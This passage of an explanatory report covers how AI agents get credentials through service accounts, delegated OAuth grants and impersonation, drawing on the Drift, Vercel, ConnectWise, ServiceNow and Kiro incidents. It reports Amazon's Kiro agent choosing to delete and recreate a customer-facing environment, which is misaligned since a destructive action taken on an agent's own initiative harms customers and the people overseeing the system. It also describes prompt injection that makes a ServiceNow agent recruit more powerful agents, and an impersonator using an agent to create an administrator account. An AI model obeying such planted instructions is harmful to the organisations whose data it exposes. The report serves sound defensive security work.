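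Because the researchers deployed the malicious agent themselves, this experiment measured how far it could reach but not how easily an outsider could plant one. Unit 42 suggests that attackers could disguise such an agent as a ready-made assistant for others to download. Insiders may have had an easier route. In *Double Agent*, a January post for the security company XM Cyber, Shparaga and Hasson (2026) reported that default settings on the same hosting service let low-privileged users take over the more powerful roles of Google's service accounts.

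The demonstration also shows a weakness of automatically issued credentials. The malicious tool ran inside the agent, so it could request a token on every call even though nobody had left a secret in a file. Narrower permissions would have reduced the damage, but a shorter token lifetime would have made little difference while the tool kept running.

### Attackers acting as applications

Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (November 5, 2026) describes attackers who found OAuth application secrets on GitHub and used them to act as those applications. The attackers used AI agents to find the secrets and to work inside the victims' tenants.

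*Hackers enlist Artex to scan GitHub repositories for exposed secrets* (Jones, 2026) reports that the sign-ins began on October 28 and came from a single internet address. In one case, the attackers stole credentials and copied data from Azure Key Vaults and Storage Accounts, and misused Azure AI services. A key vault holds passwords and keys for other systems, so an application that can read one may give an attacker much more access than its own roles suggest. A reviewer should count the systems those keys open as part of the application's blast radius.

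IntelFusions' *Stolen ConnectWise backup credential opens 162 M365 tenants* (2026) describes an earlier incident, in October, in which an attacker used a backup application's credential to obtain tokens in customers' tenants. ConnectWise sells software to firms that manage other companies' IT, including a backup service for Microsoft 365. The backup application needed read access to mailboxes, files, Teams and directory data to copy them, and had write access to restore them. ConnectWise kept the credential in its own tenant, so customers could not have prevented the theft. Their multi-factor authentication didn't help either, because no user was signing in.

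The security company Huntress had confirmed unauthorized sign-ins in 162 tenants by the evening of October 16. Security Buzz's *One Stolen ConnectWise Credential Reached Nearly 1,000 Microsoft 365 Tenants* (2026) gave a much higher total in November. Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026) attributes the attack to a group it calls Storm-0940. The backup service isn't an AI agent, but an agent with a service account signs in the same way, and someone who stole the agent's credential wouldn't need to hijack the model.

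In one customer's tenant, a different ConnectWise application gave itself the Global Administrator role, the most powerful in Microsoft 365. It then added secrets, valid until 2028, to two other applications, one of which belonged to Huntress. This took about five minutes. Huntress did not establish that the same attacker was responsible, because this activity happened about two and a half hours before the first known sign-ins with the stolen credential, and the log recorded no source address.

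Because of those added secrets, replacing the stolen credential isn't enough. Huntress told customers to disable the affected application, remove any administrator roles they had not granted, and check every other application for recently added secrets and certificates, starting with security and management tools. Customers were to keep ConnectWise's applications disabled until the company confirmed that it had reset every credential. The same steps make sense when an AI agent's secret leaks, since an attacker may have used the agent's permissions to create other ways in.

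### One name in the log and one account to disable

A dedicated service account makes actions easier to attribute. If "support-agent" deletes a ticket, investigators don't have to ask whether the support manager did it by hand. A program's sign-ins also tend to be more regular than a person's. ConnectWise's backup application normally connected from private addresses inside Azure, so requests from a commercial hosting provider stood out. IntelFusions adds that the attacker moved from one tenant to the next within a few seconds, which suggested a script with a list of targets.

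The log entry shows the same account whether the real agent or a thief is using the credential. It also doesn't show who asked the agent to act, so Microsoft recommends that the agent's own records include the user, if there is one, and a shared reference number that links the request to each later action. Some actions are not logged at all. Microsoft 365 did not log reads of directory data through the interface the attacker used, so Huntress could not rule out that the attacker had copied some of that data.

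If an agent has its own account, responders can stop it by disabling that account, without cutting off any employee's mail or making anyone change a password. Some systems may not stop accepting the agent's tokens immediately. Huntress advised customers to disable the ConnectWise application but not delete it, because deletion would have removed their recorded approval and they would have had to grant it again later.

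Disabling the account also stops every workflow that depends on it. Disabling the application paused backups for ConnectWise's customers but left their mail, files and existing backups intact. Palmer (2026) reported on October 19 in *ConnectWise Shuts Off Cloud Services* that ConnectWise itself had taken Cloud Backup and two other services offline. Two days later, the company expected to restore them in stages over several days, according to Burke (2026) in *MSPs Scramble To Determine Microsoft 365 Tenant Impact*.

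A team that doesn't know what an account supports may hesitate to disable it. According to the headline in The Hacker News, this uncertainty is why leaked credentials are replaced slowly, and it is a plausible reason why so many secrets from 2022 still worked. For the support agent, the owner should record in advance that disabling the account will stop new tickets, and name someone who can open urgent ones by hand.

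Separate accounts for the support agent and the nightly reporting script would keep the interruption small, but most companies don't yet give agents their own accounts. According to a figure cited by Otsuka and colleagues, only 21.9% of organizations treat agents as independent principals, while the rest run them on shared keys or people's credentials. Splitting one agent's work across several accounts would reduce the interruption further, but someone has to review the roles on each new account.

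## Delegated OAuth grants: the agent acts with a user's permission

A delegated OAuth grant is designed to stop people from using an agent to get information from messages they aren't allowed to open. A temporary worker can do this when the agent uses a service account, because the mail service can't identify who made the request. With a delegated grant, the agent receives part of one user's access, so the mail service can check that user's rights on every request.

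In August 2025, attackers used tokens stolen from an AI tool against hundreds of companies. In April 2026, a software hosting company disclosed a breach it had traced to tokens stolen from another AI tool. Both breaches spread further than the people who approved the grants probably expected.

### From the consent screen to silent renewal

Before anyone can connect an agent, its developer registers it with the company that runs the authorization server. Google issues each application a client ID, which identifies it publicly, and gives an application that runs on a web server a client secret as well. If the support team's mail were on Google, the manager would connect the support agent like this:

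1. The manager clicks "Connect" in the agent's settings. The agent sends the manager's browser to a Google address that includes the scopes it wants, such as reading mail.
2. Google signs the manager in and shows a consent screen with the requested permissions. The manager can approve some of them and refuse the rest.
3. Google sends the browser back to the agent with an authorization code. The agent's server exchanges the code for an access token and a refresh token, and learns which scopes the manager actually approved.
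4. The agent sends the access token with each request for mail, and uses the refresh token to get a new one when it expires.

The authorization code passes through the browser, where other software might capture it. The code alone is of little use, because the agent's server must also present the client secret to exchange it for an access token.

The manager takes part only in the first two steps. At each renewal, Microsoft checks whether its policies still allow the access, and if they do, the user sees nothing. Microsoft's refresh tokens last 90 days by default for most applications, and each use produces a new one, so an agent that runs every day could keep its access for years after a single click. Microsoft leaves the old refresh token valid when it issues the replacement, so a copy in a forgotten backup may still work.

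Google's refresh tokens can stop working if they go unused for six months or the user revokes access, among other reasons listed in Unified.to's *Why Google OAuth Returns* (2026). An agent that checks mail every morning is unlikely to lose access through inactivity.

A refresh token can also give access to more than one service. Microsoft ties each refresh token to a user and an application, not to a particular service, so the application, or a thief who can use its refresh token, can get access tokens for mail, files and anything else the application has permission to use.

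### The overlap between the user's rights and the scope

The agent should be able to perform only actions that the user's own rights allow and that fall within the scope the user approved.

Suppose the support manager is allowed to read the support mailbox and create or delete tickets, but not to open payroll records. The manager authorizes the agent to read mail and create tickets. The agent can't delete tickets, because the scope doesn't cover deletion. It couldn't open payroll records even if someone added a payroll scope by mistake, because the manager isn't allowed to open them. If the temporary worker connected the same agent, it could summarize only the tickets assigned to that worker.

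The service that holds the data has to enforce both the scope and the user's own rights. Ibrahim and Li (2026) point out in *Overlaying Governance* that a scope restricts what an application may do for a user but doesn't define what that user may do. The ticketing system still has to look up the user's rights and apply them. If it checks only the scope, the agent can reach every ticket that any user could.

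An agent's access can also grow when the user's rights do, without a new consent screen or anyone at the company approving the change for the agent. If the manager moves to finance and gains access to payroll, an agent that already holds a payroll scope gains that access too.

If an administrator who can see everything approves the grant, the user's rights hardly restrict the agent, so the limits have to come from the scope. After losing data through a vendor's connection in 2025, the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare (2025) advised companies not to use administrator accounts for vendors. A dedicated account with few rights is safer, but it does not represent the person who made the request, so the grant then works much like a service account.

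### Broad consent and forgotten grants

Employees can often approve a grant without involving the security team. The Hacker News' *Bring Your Own Agent* (October 2026) described employees connecting their personal AI agents to work accounts by clicking "Allow". The article reads like a security vendor's contribution, but Google's documentation supports the point. By default, Workspace users can sign in to any third-party application, which can then request any of their Google data.

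Administrators can change this default by requiring approval for unfamiliar applications or choosing the exact scopes that a particular application may request. They can also restrict high-risk scopes, which for Gmail include read-only access to mail. The support agent would then not work until an administrator approved it. The administrator would make the decision instead of the employee, who wants the agent to work and has little reason to examine each permission.

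Google advises developers to request a scope only when a feature needs it. For example, an application would ask for calendar access when the user first clicks a button to save an event. This is harder with an agent, which chooses its steps as it works, so the easy solution is to request every scope it might need at the start.

Ibrahim and Li argue that fixed consent poorly suits agents, which can devise actions that nobody listed when the user approved the scope. They would attach conditions to each delegation, such as an expiry after ten seconds or a rule that the agent may edit proposals but not budgets. The service would check these conditions at every request. They proved that their method preserves a company's existing access rules and measured its speed on synthetic data. Whether ordinary users would write sensible conditions is still unknown.

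A grant can also remain active after the company has stopped using the product, because canceling the contract doesn't revoke it. Someone has to do that separately. SpyCloud, a security company, was a former customer of the chat product Drift when attackers stole Drift's tokens, and it ended the token's access to its systems only after it learned of the incident. Trend Micro, another security company, concludes that nobody had deactivated the token when the contract ended, which is consistent with SpyCloud's own notice.

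Each customer approves its own grant, but the vendor stores the tokens for all of them. An attacker who breaks into the vendor can therefore reach many unrelated companies, even if each chose its scopes carefully.

### The Drift breach of August 2025

Salesloft's Drift is an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites to talk to visitors. Many of these companies connected Drift to Salesforce, where they kept their customer records. An administrator logged in to Salesforce and authorized the connection, and Drift stored the resulting tokens.

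Salesloft's *Trust Center* traces the breach to the company's GitHub account. Between March and June 2025, the attacker used that account to download source code and add a guest user. The attacker then entered Drift's Amazon Web Services (AWS) environment and took the OAuth tokens for customers' connections.

*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), an advisory from Google's threat researchers, dates the thefts from Salesforce to between August 8 and at least August 18. The attacker counted the records of each type and then exported large numbers of them. The main aim appears to have been to find more credentials, since the attacker searched the stolen data for passwords, AWS keys and tokens for the data platform Snowflake. The attacker got in with valid tokens, not through a vulnerability in Salesforce's core platform.

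SC Media put the number of affected organizations at more than 700. It is safer to read this as the number potentially affected, because a stolen token didn't always lead to stolen data. Okta's *The Salesloft incident* explains that the attacker tried a stolen Drift token against Okta and failed because the company accepted Salesforce connections only from approved IP addresses.

The token worked at Cloudflare, which reports that the attacker first signed in to its Salesforce system on August 12 and spent parts of the next two days studying how the company handled support cases. The attacker returned on August 16 to count the cases and exported them the next day in a little over three minutes. The attacker then deleted the export job, but Cloudflare could reconstruct the theft from the remaining logs.

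The attacker got the text of the support cases and customers' contact details, but no attached files. Customers had sometimes pasted passwords or keys into their support requests, and Cloudflare found that the stolen text included 104 of its own API tokens, which are credentials that let a program use a service. It replaced all of them and saw no sign that anyone had misused them. An access token that lasted only an hour would not have prevented the export, which took just three minutes.

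Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens for Salesforce on August 20, three days after the export from Cloudflare. Salesforce also removed Drift from its app store. The two companies notified Cloudflare on August 23. Cloudflare disabled the Drift user account, revoked the connection's client ID and secrets, and removed Salesloft's software. It also disconnected all other third-party products from Salesforce and reconnected them one at a time with new secrets. Cloudflare notified affected customers on September 2.

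At first Salesloft believed the breach had affected only customers who connected Drift to Salesforce. On August 28, Larsen and colleagues confirmed that the attacker had also stolen Drift Email tokens and used them on August 9 to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. They now advised customers to treat every token stored in Drift or connected to it as potentially compromised. Google revoked the Drift Email tokens and disabled the connection between Drift and Workspace.

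The case of Elastic, a search software company, shows why the wider warning mattered. Elastic investigated because it used Drift, even though it had not been notified that the breach affected it. Its Salesforce data was untouched, but Drift Email had exposed one employee's email account.

Delegation partly limited the attack in Google Workspace, where the attacker could reach only the accounts that someone had connected to Drift. By contrast, the ConnectWise backup application had permission to read every customer mailbox it protected, because it acted under its own identity. Delegation reduced how much of each company's email the attacker could reach, but not the number of companies.

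Salesloft took Drift offline on September 5 and brought it back on September 16. By then it had replaced the client keys that Drift used to identify itself, which invalidated the affected OAuth tokens. Salesloft couldn't revoke the API keys that customers had given Drift for other services, so those customers had to revoke them at each service. SecurityWeek reports that Salesforce had cut off its connection to Salesloft's main product as a precaution and that the connection resumed on September 7.

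The same kind of attack happened again within weeks. Starting in late October 2025, attackers stole tokens from Gainsight, another business software vendor, and used them against an undisclosed number of Salesforce customers, according to Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight*.

### The Vercel breach of April 2026

Vercel hosts websites and applications for software developers. In April 2026 it traced a breach of its internal systems to Context.ai, a small company whose AI tool a Vercel employee had used.

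In June 2025, Context.ai released a suite of AI agents that could build presentations, documents and spreadsheets. Users could also let the agents act in their other applications. Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026) says that Vercel was not a customer, but that at least one Vercel employee signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions. Vercel's Google Workspace settings appear to have allowed this.

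Context.ai discovered an intruder in its AWS environment in March 2026. It hired CrowdStrike to investigate, informed one affected customer, and shut down the environment and the product. It didn't learn until April, after Vercel provided more information, that the intruder had probably also taken some users' OAuth tokens before the shutdown. Shutting down Context.ai's servers couldn't cancel those tokens because Google had issued them.

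Accounts differ on when the intrusion began. Trend Micro's *The Vercel Breach* (2026) first dated it to June 2024, then corrected this to about February 2026, when malware infected a Context.ai employee's computer. This cut the estimated duration from 22 months to about two. Context.ai's statement dates the intrusion into its AWS environment to March. The February and March dates probably refer to two stages of one attack, in which the attackers first stole an employee's credentials and then used them against the company's cloud.

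According to Vercel's security bulletin (Vercel, 2026), the attacker used the access gained through Context.ai to take over the employee's Google Workspace account, and then got into the employee's Vercel account. The attacker then moved through Vercel's internal systems and read some customers' environment variables, which are settings that a program reads when it runs. They often include database passwords and keys for other services.

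The attacker's method for turning one application's token into control of the whole Google account is not public. Trend Micro suggests that credentials found in the employee's email or files might have helped the attacker move into Vercel's systems later. A scope restricts the requests a token can make, but not what an attacker can do with the information they return. Someone who can read an employee's mail may find a password or login link for a system the grant never covered. The Drift attacker searched support cases for the same reason.

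Vercel lets developers mark an environment variable as "sensitive", which prevents anyone from reading its value later. The attacker obtained variables without that mark. According to Trend Micro, the mark was off by default and developers had to set it for each variable. Vercel first identified a limited group of affected customers and later a small number of additional accounts. It also found a few compromised accounts that seemed unrelated to this breach. Vercel worked with GitHub, Microsoft and others to check the software packages it publishes and found no tampering.

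Vercel's customers had no relationship with Context.ai, but some of them had to replace their database passwords and keys because a Vercel employee had once tried Context.ai's product. Vercel warned them that deleting their projects wouldn't be enough, because the stolen keys would still give access to other systems. It also published the ID of Context.ai's Google application so that other companies could search for it. The compromise of that application may have affected hundreds of users across many organizations.

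A Vercel customer's key may have leaked before the public knew about the breach. Trend Micro cites the customer, who said OpenAI warned him on April 10 about a leaked key that he kept only in Vercel. Vercel published its bulletin on April 19. This is one person's report and doesn't establish that Vercel knew earlier, but it is a good reason to take automated leak warnings seriously. Vercel closed the incident on October 16, 2026, almost six months after the bulletin, after completing all its remediation work.

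### Stolen tokens and deceived agents

In both breaches the attacker stole tokens from a vendor. Nobody is known to have tricked Drift's chat agent or Context.ai's agents into misusing their access. The breaches are therefore good evidence of how far an attacker can get with a delegated grant, but not of how often prompt injection succeeds or how much harm a deceived agent would do. An ordinary calendar application with the same tokens would have exposed its customers in the same way.

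An attacker who steals an agent's token can use it from any computer and make any request that the scope allows. Deceiving the agent gives the attacker only the tools its developer built, and the model may refuse to use them. Stealing Drift's tokens gave the attacker access to hundreds of companies, while a malicious email to one company's support agent would usually expose only what that agent can reach.

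A deceived agent could be harder to notice than a stolen token, however. Salesloft told customers that all genuine Drift traffic came from a known set of internet addresses, so they could treat successful connections from anywhere else as suspicious. Okta's address restriction blocked the stolen token because the request came from an unapproved address. Neither measure would help against a deceived agent, because its requests would come from the vendor's usual servers. Investigators would have to compare what the agent read and did with what the user had asked for.

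The AI product may still have contributed to the Vercel breach. Employees have a reason to give an agent more access than they would give a simpler tool, because it needs to work across many of their applications. That seems likely to be why the employee chose "Allow All", though Context.ai's statement doesn't give the employee's reasons.

### What each response action leaves working

A responder who suspects an agent with a delegated grant can reset the user's password, end the user's sessions, revoke that user's grant, or block the application for the whole organization. The first two may leave the agent's access intact, although people often treat them as a complete remedy for a compromised account. The results in Google Workspace are as follows.

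| Action | What it cuts off | What it can leave working |
|---|---|---|
| Reset the user's password | Sign-ins with the old password, and tokens for applications with mail scopes | An agent with access only to the user's calendar |
| Reset the user's sign-in cookies | The user's Google sessions in browsers and on devices | The agent's grant |
| Remove the application from the user's account | That application's access to that user's data | Other users' grants, and anyone signed in as the user |
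| Block the application for the organization | That application's access to all users' Google data | The agent's access to systems outside Google |

#### Resetting the password

OAuth lets an application work without the user's password, so changing the password doesn't necessarily end the application's access. Trend Micro's statement that OAuth tokens survive password changes is too broad for Google accounts, though. According to Google's *Automatic OAuth 2.0 token revocation upon password change*, a change revokes both access and refresh tokens for applications that use mail scopes. If Context.ai's "Allow All" grant included mail, as seems likely, resetting the Vercel employee's password should have revoked that token.

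Google makes an exception for programs built with Apps Script, its scripting tool, which keep their tokens after a password change even if they read mail. Grants without mail scopes can also keep working. Nylas' *Why do Google accounts with `calendar` scopes aren't turning invalid*, a support page from a company that connects software to users' calendars, confirms this for calendar-only grants. A password reset would interrupt the support agent, which reads mail, but not an agent that only schedules meetings.

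At Microsoft, whether a password change revokes an agent's refresh token depends on who changes the password and where. According to Microsoft's documentation as of July 2025, if an application can keep a secret, as an agent on a vendor's server can, its token still works after the user changes the password or an administrator resets it in the Azure portal. Microsoft revokes the token if the administrator uses the Microsoft Entra or Microsoft 365 admin center instead. A responder who doesn't know this could easily believe that an agent had lost its access when its token still worked. The team should test the procedure on a spare account before an incident, particularly because Microsoft may have changed the behavior since July 2025.

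Insinuator's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID* (2026) explains that Microsoft can also notify some services promptly after certain events, including a password change. Those services can then reject an access token before it expires. But if the agent's refresh token survived the password change, the agent can presumably obtain another access token.

#### Ending sessions

Ending a session signs a person out, which is the right response to a stolen laptop whose browser may still be signed in. A Google Workspace administrator does this by resetting the user's sign-in cookies, the small files that keep a browser signed in. Google lists removing third-party applications' access as an additional step, so a responder shouldn't assume that signing the manager out also disconnects the support agent.

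If the company uses another provider for its logins, the user's session with that provider may let someone sign straight back in to Google. Google's *Manage a user's security settings* tells administrators to end that session first.

Microsoft's single sign-out is easy to confuse with its command for revoking a user's sign-in sessions. Single sign-out leaves an agent's refresh token working, but the revocation command cancels all of the user's refresh tokens, including those held by agents. The command therefore stops more than the equivalent action at Google, and it also interrupts every other application the user has connected.

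Neither company can directly end a session that another application has created. If an attacker has signed in to the agent vendor's website as the support manager, Microsoft can stop issuing new tokens, but the vendor has to end that session. Until it does, the attacker might still read the agent's past conversations and any mail the agent has stored.

#### Withdrawing one user's grant

Withdrawing the grant removes the agent's permission without making the user change a password or sign in again elsewhere. It is the most precise action when the agent is misbehaving but the user's account is safe. For instance, if a malicious email misdirects the support agent, nobody has stolen the manager's password, so changing it would not remove the cause.

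The user can easily undo a withdrawal of permission. Google warns that the application regains access if the user signs in to it again. A manager who finds the agent disconnected on Monday morning might reconnect it, perhaps while the malicious email is still in the mailbox. The responder needs to tell the manager what happened, or block the application until the investigation ends.

Withdrawing a grant also doesn't stop an attacker who no longer needs the original token. In the Vercel breach, the attacker took over the employee's Google account and then got into Vercel's systems. Removing Context.ai's grant at that stage would not have signed the attacker out of the account or the systems.

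#### Blocking the application

When an application's vendor is breached, more than one employee's token may be at risk. Google lets an administrator block the application's access to all users' data by selecting the top level of the organization. The block also stops employees from reconnecting the application, and it doesn't affect their passwords or other applications.

Blocking an application for the whole organization doesn't block it in a department that already has its own setting for that application, because the department's setting stays in force. If the sales department's setting marks a compromised agent as trusted, the responder has to change that setting too. A newly connected application can also take a day or two to appear in Google's list of connected applications, so the list may not show an agent that an employee connected that morning.

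Google can block access only to its own services. If the support agent reads mail from Google but creates tickets in another company's system, blocking it completely in Google Workspace would not remove its permission to create tickets.

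## User impersonation: the agent acts as the user

A service can block an agent only if it can identify the agent. When the support agent impersonates the support manager, its requests to the ticketing system appear to come from the manager, so the system can't block the agent without blocking the manager too. The agent can also do whatever the manager can do in that system.

This arrangement seems common. Just under a third of organizations run their agents on credentials inherited from people, by subtraction from figures that Otsuka and colleagues cite and assuming the categories don't overlap. Many of these organizations probably never decided to do this. A developer starts a coding agent on a computer already logged in to the company's cloud, and the agent uses that login.

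### The user and the agent in a token

The token exchange standard by Jones and colleagues supports both impersonation and delegation, and which one results can depend on whether the request includes a second token. Suppose the support agent has a token that identifies the manager and needs a new one for the ticketing system. The agent sends the manager's token to the authorization server as the "subject token". If it also sends a token that identifies itself, the "actor token", the server can issue a token that names both the manager and the agent. Without an actor token, delegation is impossible and the new token names only the manager.

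These tokens are often JSON Web Tokens, which are signed lists of labeled fields. An impersonation token for the support agent might contain the following, leaving out the expiry time and signature:

```json
{
  "aud": "https://tickets.example.com",
  "sub": "manager@example.com",
  "scope": "tickets.create"
}
```

The "aud" field (audience) names the system that should accept the token, and "sub" (subject) names the user. The ticketing system would log the new ticket like this:

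```
09:14:02  user=manager@example.com  action=create_ticket  ticket=4821
```

A delegation token adds an "act" field, which names the actor:

```json
{
  "aud": "https://tickets.example.com",
  "sub": "manager@example.com",
  "scope": "tickets.create",
  "act": { "sub": "support-agent" }
}
```

The log entry can now include the agent:

```
09:14:02  user=manager@example.com  actor=support-agent  action=create_ticket  ticket=4821
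```

Developers often call the token an agent uses to act for a user an on-behalf-of token, but that label doesn't guarantee that the token has an "act" field naming the agent. Even if it does, the agent's name appears in the log only if the ticketing system reads the field and records it. A security team should decode a sample token and check the log entry it produces.

The "act" field also lets the ticketing system treat the agent differently from the manager. It could let the manager delete tickets by hand but refuse the same request from the agent. The authorization server can impose a limit earlier, because a user's token may contain a "may_act" field that names who may act for that user.

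If the support agent passes work to another agent, the new token can name both, with the earlier actor nested inside the current one. The nested names help an investigator trace a chain of agents. However, a service that follows the standard must ignore earlier actors when it decides whether to allow a request, so it can't use their names to reject work that a compromised agent started.

Jones and colleagues point out that a limited scope, a short lifetime or a single-use rule can restrict an impersonation token. A short lifetime is particularly useful because the exchange doesn't tie the two tokens closely together, so revoking the manager's original token may leave the agent's new one working.

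Support for naming the agent is still uneven. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) explains that existing standards don't define a consistent way to use the "act" claim across several common token types, or to state what kind of actor it names. The proposal was an individual draft, due to expire on November 1, 2026. South wants to replace impersonation with delegation that keeps the agent identifiable, but both the authorization server and the receiving service have to support that delegation.

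### Three routes to impersonation

An administrator can let an application act as any user in the organization. Google Workspace calls this domain-wide delegation, although it works by impersonation. The administrator approves a service account for certain scopes, and the account can then obtain an access token to act as any user. Setup requires super administrator privileges, according to Google's *Control API access with domain-wide delegation*, and employees see no consent screen.

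Sim, a platform for building AI agents, suggests a workflow that goes through a list of employees, impersonates each one to read their Google Docs, and copies the documents to a shared knowledge base. None of the employees has to sign in. Google would enforce each employee's access limits while the workflow read the documents, but not after it copied them. Unless the knowledge base had its own restrictions, everyone who used it could read documents that their owners had not shared with anyone.

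An agent can also work inside a user's logged-in browser. The manager signs in to the ticketing website, with a second factor if the site requires one, and then lets the agent operate the page. The browser attaches the manager's session cookie to each request, whether the manager or the agent clicked. South warns that such agents bypass the usual authorization controls on programs. The manager never approves a scope, so an agent that OAuth would have limited to creating tickets can also click "Delete".

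A coding agent usually gets its access from a developer's local login. Command-line tools for cloud services save credentials on the computer so that the developer doesn't have to sign in for every command. If the agent runs commands under the developer's account, those tools use the same saved credentials. The cloud provider then receives a valid request under the developer's identity, even if the developer is away from the computer.

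### Impersonating one user or any user

An agent in the manager's browser can act only as the manager unless it finds someone else's credentials. An agent with organization-wide rights can choose which user to act as, so its blast radius includes everything any employee can reach within the approved scopes.

Google's *Domain-wide delegation best practices* says scopes restrict the types of data a service account can access but not which users it can impersonate. If an administrator approves a scope for reading mail so the agent can read the support mailbox, the agent can also read the chief executive's mail. Removing the administrator's mailbox access wouldn't change this, because the agent no longer depends on the rights of the person who set it up.

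An agent that can choose which user to act as can also defeat rules that require two people. Suppose a payment system requires one employee to request a large refund and another to approve it. An agent that can act as any user of that system could do both under different employees' names, and the log would make it look as if two people had followed the rule.

Google advises companies to avoid domain-wide delegation if a service account's own access or ordinary OAuth consent would be enough. Companies that do need it should keep the service account in a separate cloud project that few people can edit. Otherwise, a developer with enough control over the project might be able to obtain tokens through the account and read any employee's mail without being a Workspace administrator. Google also recommends using its signing service instead of a downloadable key, since anyone who copied the key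 could impersonate employees from another computer.

### The ServiceNow flaw

Companies use ServiceNow's software to run IT support and other internal processes. On January 12, 2026, ServiceNow disclosed a flaw that could have let someone who had not logged in impersonate one of its customers' users and do whatever that user was entitled to do. MITRE's *CVE-2025-12420* (2026), the flaw's entry in a public catalog, rates its severity at 9.3 out of 10.

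AppOmni, the security company that found the flaw, reports that an attacker needed to know only the victim's email address. Multi-factor authentication and the usual company login system gave no protection, because the platform accepted the attacker as a user it had already identified.

AppOmni judged the risk from this kind of impersonation relatively small on its own, since an attacker could do little more than send messages to support staff in someone else's name. The AI agents on the same platform made it far more serious, because one of the agents supplied with the software could create records of any kind. In AppOmni's demonstration, an attacker posing as an administrator had this agent create a new account with full administrator rights. The attacker could then log in to the new account directly, so resetting the real administrator's password wouldn't have ended the attack.

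The agent asked for confirmation before it created the account and again before it granted the administrator role. The platform accepted the impersonator's answers as the administrator's. A confirmation request can catch an agent's mistake if the right person answers it, but here nothing checked who was answering.

Narrower permissions for the agent would have limited the harm. MITRE's entry classifies the flaw as "Execution with Unnecessary Privileges". If the agent had been able to create tickets but not create accounts or assign roles, someone who impersonated an administrator could have used the agent only to create tickets.

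On October 30, 2025, a week after AppOmni reported the flaw, ServiceNow fixed most of the systems it hosts. CyberScoop's *ServiceNow patches critical AI platform flaw that could allow user impersonation* reports that the company had no evidence of exploitation before the fix. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency also listed the exploitation status as "none" in January. The case therefore shows only what impersonation could have made possible.

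ServiceNow replaced the affected credentials and removed the powerful agent, but AppOmni warns that customers could recreate the problem with agents they build themselves. It recommends requiring a second login factor before linking an outside chat identity to a user, reviewing agents before deployment, and switching off unused ones. Switching off unused agents matters because an active agent could run even if nobody had connected it to a chat service. AppOmni sells protection for ServiceNow's agents, so its description of this as the most severe AI-driven vulnerability yet found deserves some skepticism, but ServiceNow has confirmed that the impersonation flaw existed.

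### Kiro and the AWS outage

In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, had played a part in an AWS outage the previous December. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarizes the report, which relied on four people familiar with the matter. They said that engineers had let Kiro make changes and that it chose to "delete and recreate the environment", interrupting a customer-facing system for 13 hours.

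According to the same report, AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the person operating them and gave them that person's permissions. The engineers also didn't need a second person's approval, which a change like this would normally require.

Amazon replied publicly that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the same problem could have occurred with any developer tool or a manual change. The interruption affected one service in one of 39 regions. The service, AWS Cost Explorer, shows customers what they are spending. Amazon said it had received no customer inquiries about the interruption. An Amazon spokesperson also confirmed the interruption to Reuters, whose reporters Palyekar, Sultan and Ghosh wrote that the region was in mainland China.

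Both sides agree that a service was interrupted. Amazon told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected" and called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence, so it seems to accept that an AI tool was in use. The reports of a 13-hour duration and a decision to delete the environment come from unnamed sources. The newspaper also reported a second outage, but an AWS spokesperson told GeekWire that it happened elsewhere in Amazon. The public accounts don't establish what access the AI tool had in that case.

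Amazon's explanation doesn't weaken the case for giving agents their own identity. An agent that uses an engineer's permissions also gets any that the engineer shouldn't have. Amazon is right that an engineer with the same role could have caused the same outage by hand. But if the receiving system could distinguish the agent from the engineer, it could require a second approval for the agent's deletions or forbid them.

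Amazon says that by default Kiro asks for authorization before it acts, although users can configure which actions it may take. The agent's own software runs this check, and the engineer already using the agent normally gives the approval. After the outage, AWS began requiring peer review for access to production systems, the live systems that customers use. This gives a second person the chance to catch a dangerous change, whether the engineer or the agent proposed it.

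Neither side has said whether AWS's logs distinguished Kiro's actions from the engineer's, so the outage is useful evidence about inherited permissions but not about lost attribution.

### Reasons to allow impersonation

With some systems, a company has little choice but to let an agent act as a user. Older business software may recognize only user accounts, with no way to register an agent or accept a token that names both the agent and the user. Cloud services can have similar limits. *Using domain-wide-delegation on Google Cloud without service account keys* (2022) lists Google interfaces that rejected service accounts' tokens, including the Cloud Identity API and parts of the Directory API. A program that used them without a person present had to act as a user.

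Impersonation also restricts the agent to what the user is allowed to do, which a service account does not. Delegation does the same without hiding the agent. For example, OpenAI's *Google Drive app and setup in ChatGPT* tells each user to connect their own Google account through OAuth, and ChatGPT can't use files that the account can't open. Impersonation is therefore most advantageous where a system can't support delegation.

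The benefit also depends on whose account the agent uses. OpenAI's *Google Workspace*, a June 2026 guide to an administrator-managed setup, describes a service account that acts on behalf of an administrator account. The service account has read-only access, so it can't change files. But if Google checks the administrator's rights, it can't also check the rights of the employee who asked the question, so ChatGPT would presumably have to apply that employee's limits itself.

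Organization-wide impersonation lets one administrator connect hundreds of employees without asking each of them to approve a grant. This avoids some of the reflexive approvals that South predicts, but employees may not know an agent can read their mail, and none of them can refuse.

### Attribution, inherited rights and human approvals

When an agent and a manager share one identity, investigators can mistake one's actions for the other's. If the log attributes the deletion of 400 tickets to the manager, the company might discipline the manager for something the agent did, or a manager who deleted them deliberately could blame the agent. Microsoft describes investigations that stall even though the logs exist, because companies never settled whether the agent was acting under its own identity, a user's permissions or a mixture of both.

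Inherited rights are most dangerous when an administrator uses the agent for a minor job. An agent that summarizes tickets only needs to read them, but if it acts as an administrator, it may also be able to create accounts. CyberScoop describes AppOmni's tests of ServiceNow agents, in which a user with few rights put malicious instructions in a data field that a more privileged user's agent later processed. That agent could then recruit more powerful agents to read restricted records or change data. The attack worked even with ServiceNow's prompt injection protection on. ServiceNow said the behavior was intentional and clarified its documentation on how customers could configure it.

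Many approval steps also rely on a person being present. A second login factor shows that the manager was probably there at sign-in, but not who is using the session an hour later. An "Are you sure?" box gives a person time to reconsider, but an agent working in the browser can click it. A company can strengthen the check by asking for approval on a separate device that the agent can't control. The request should describe the exact action, because a manager who sees only "Approve sign-in?" can't tell whether the agent is about to open a ticket or delete hundreds.

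### What investigators can still recover

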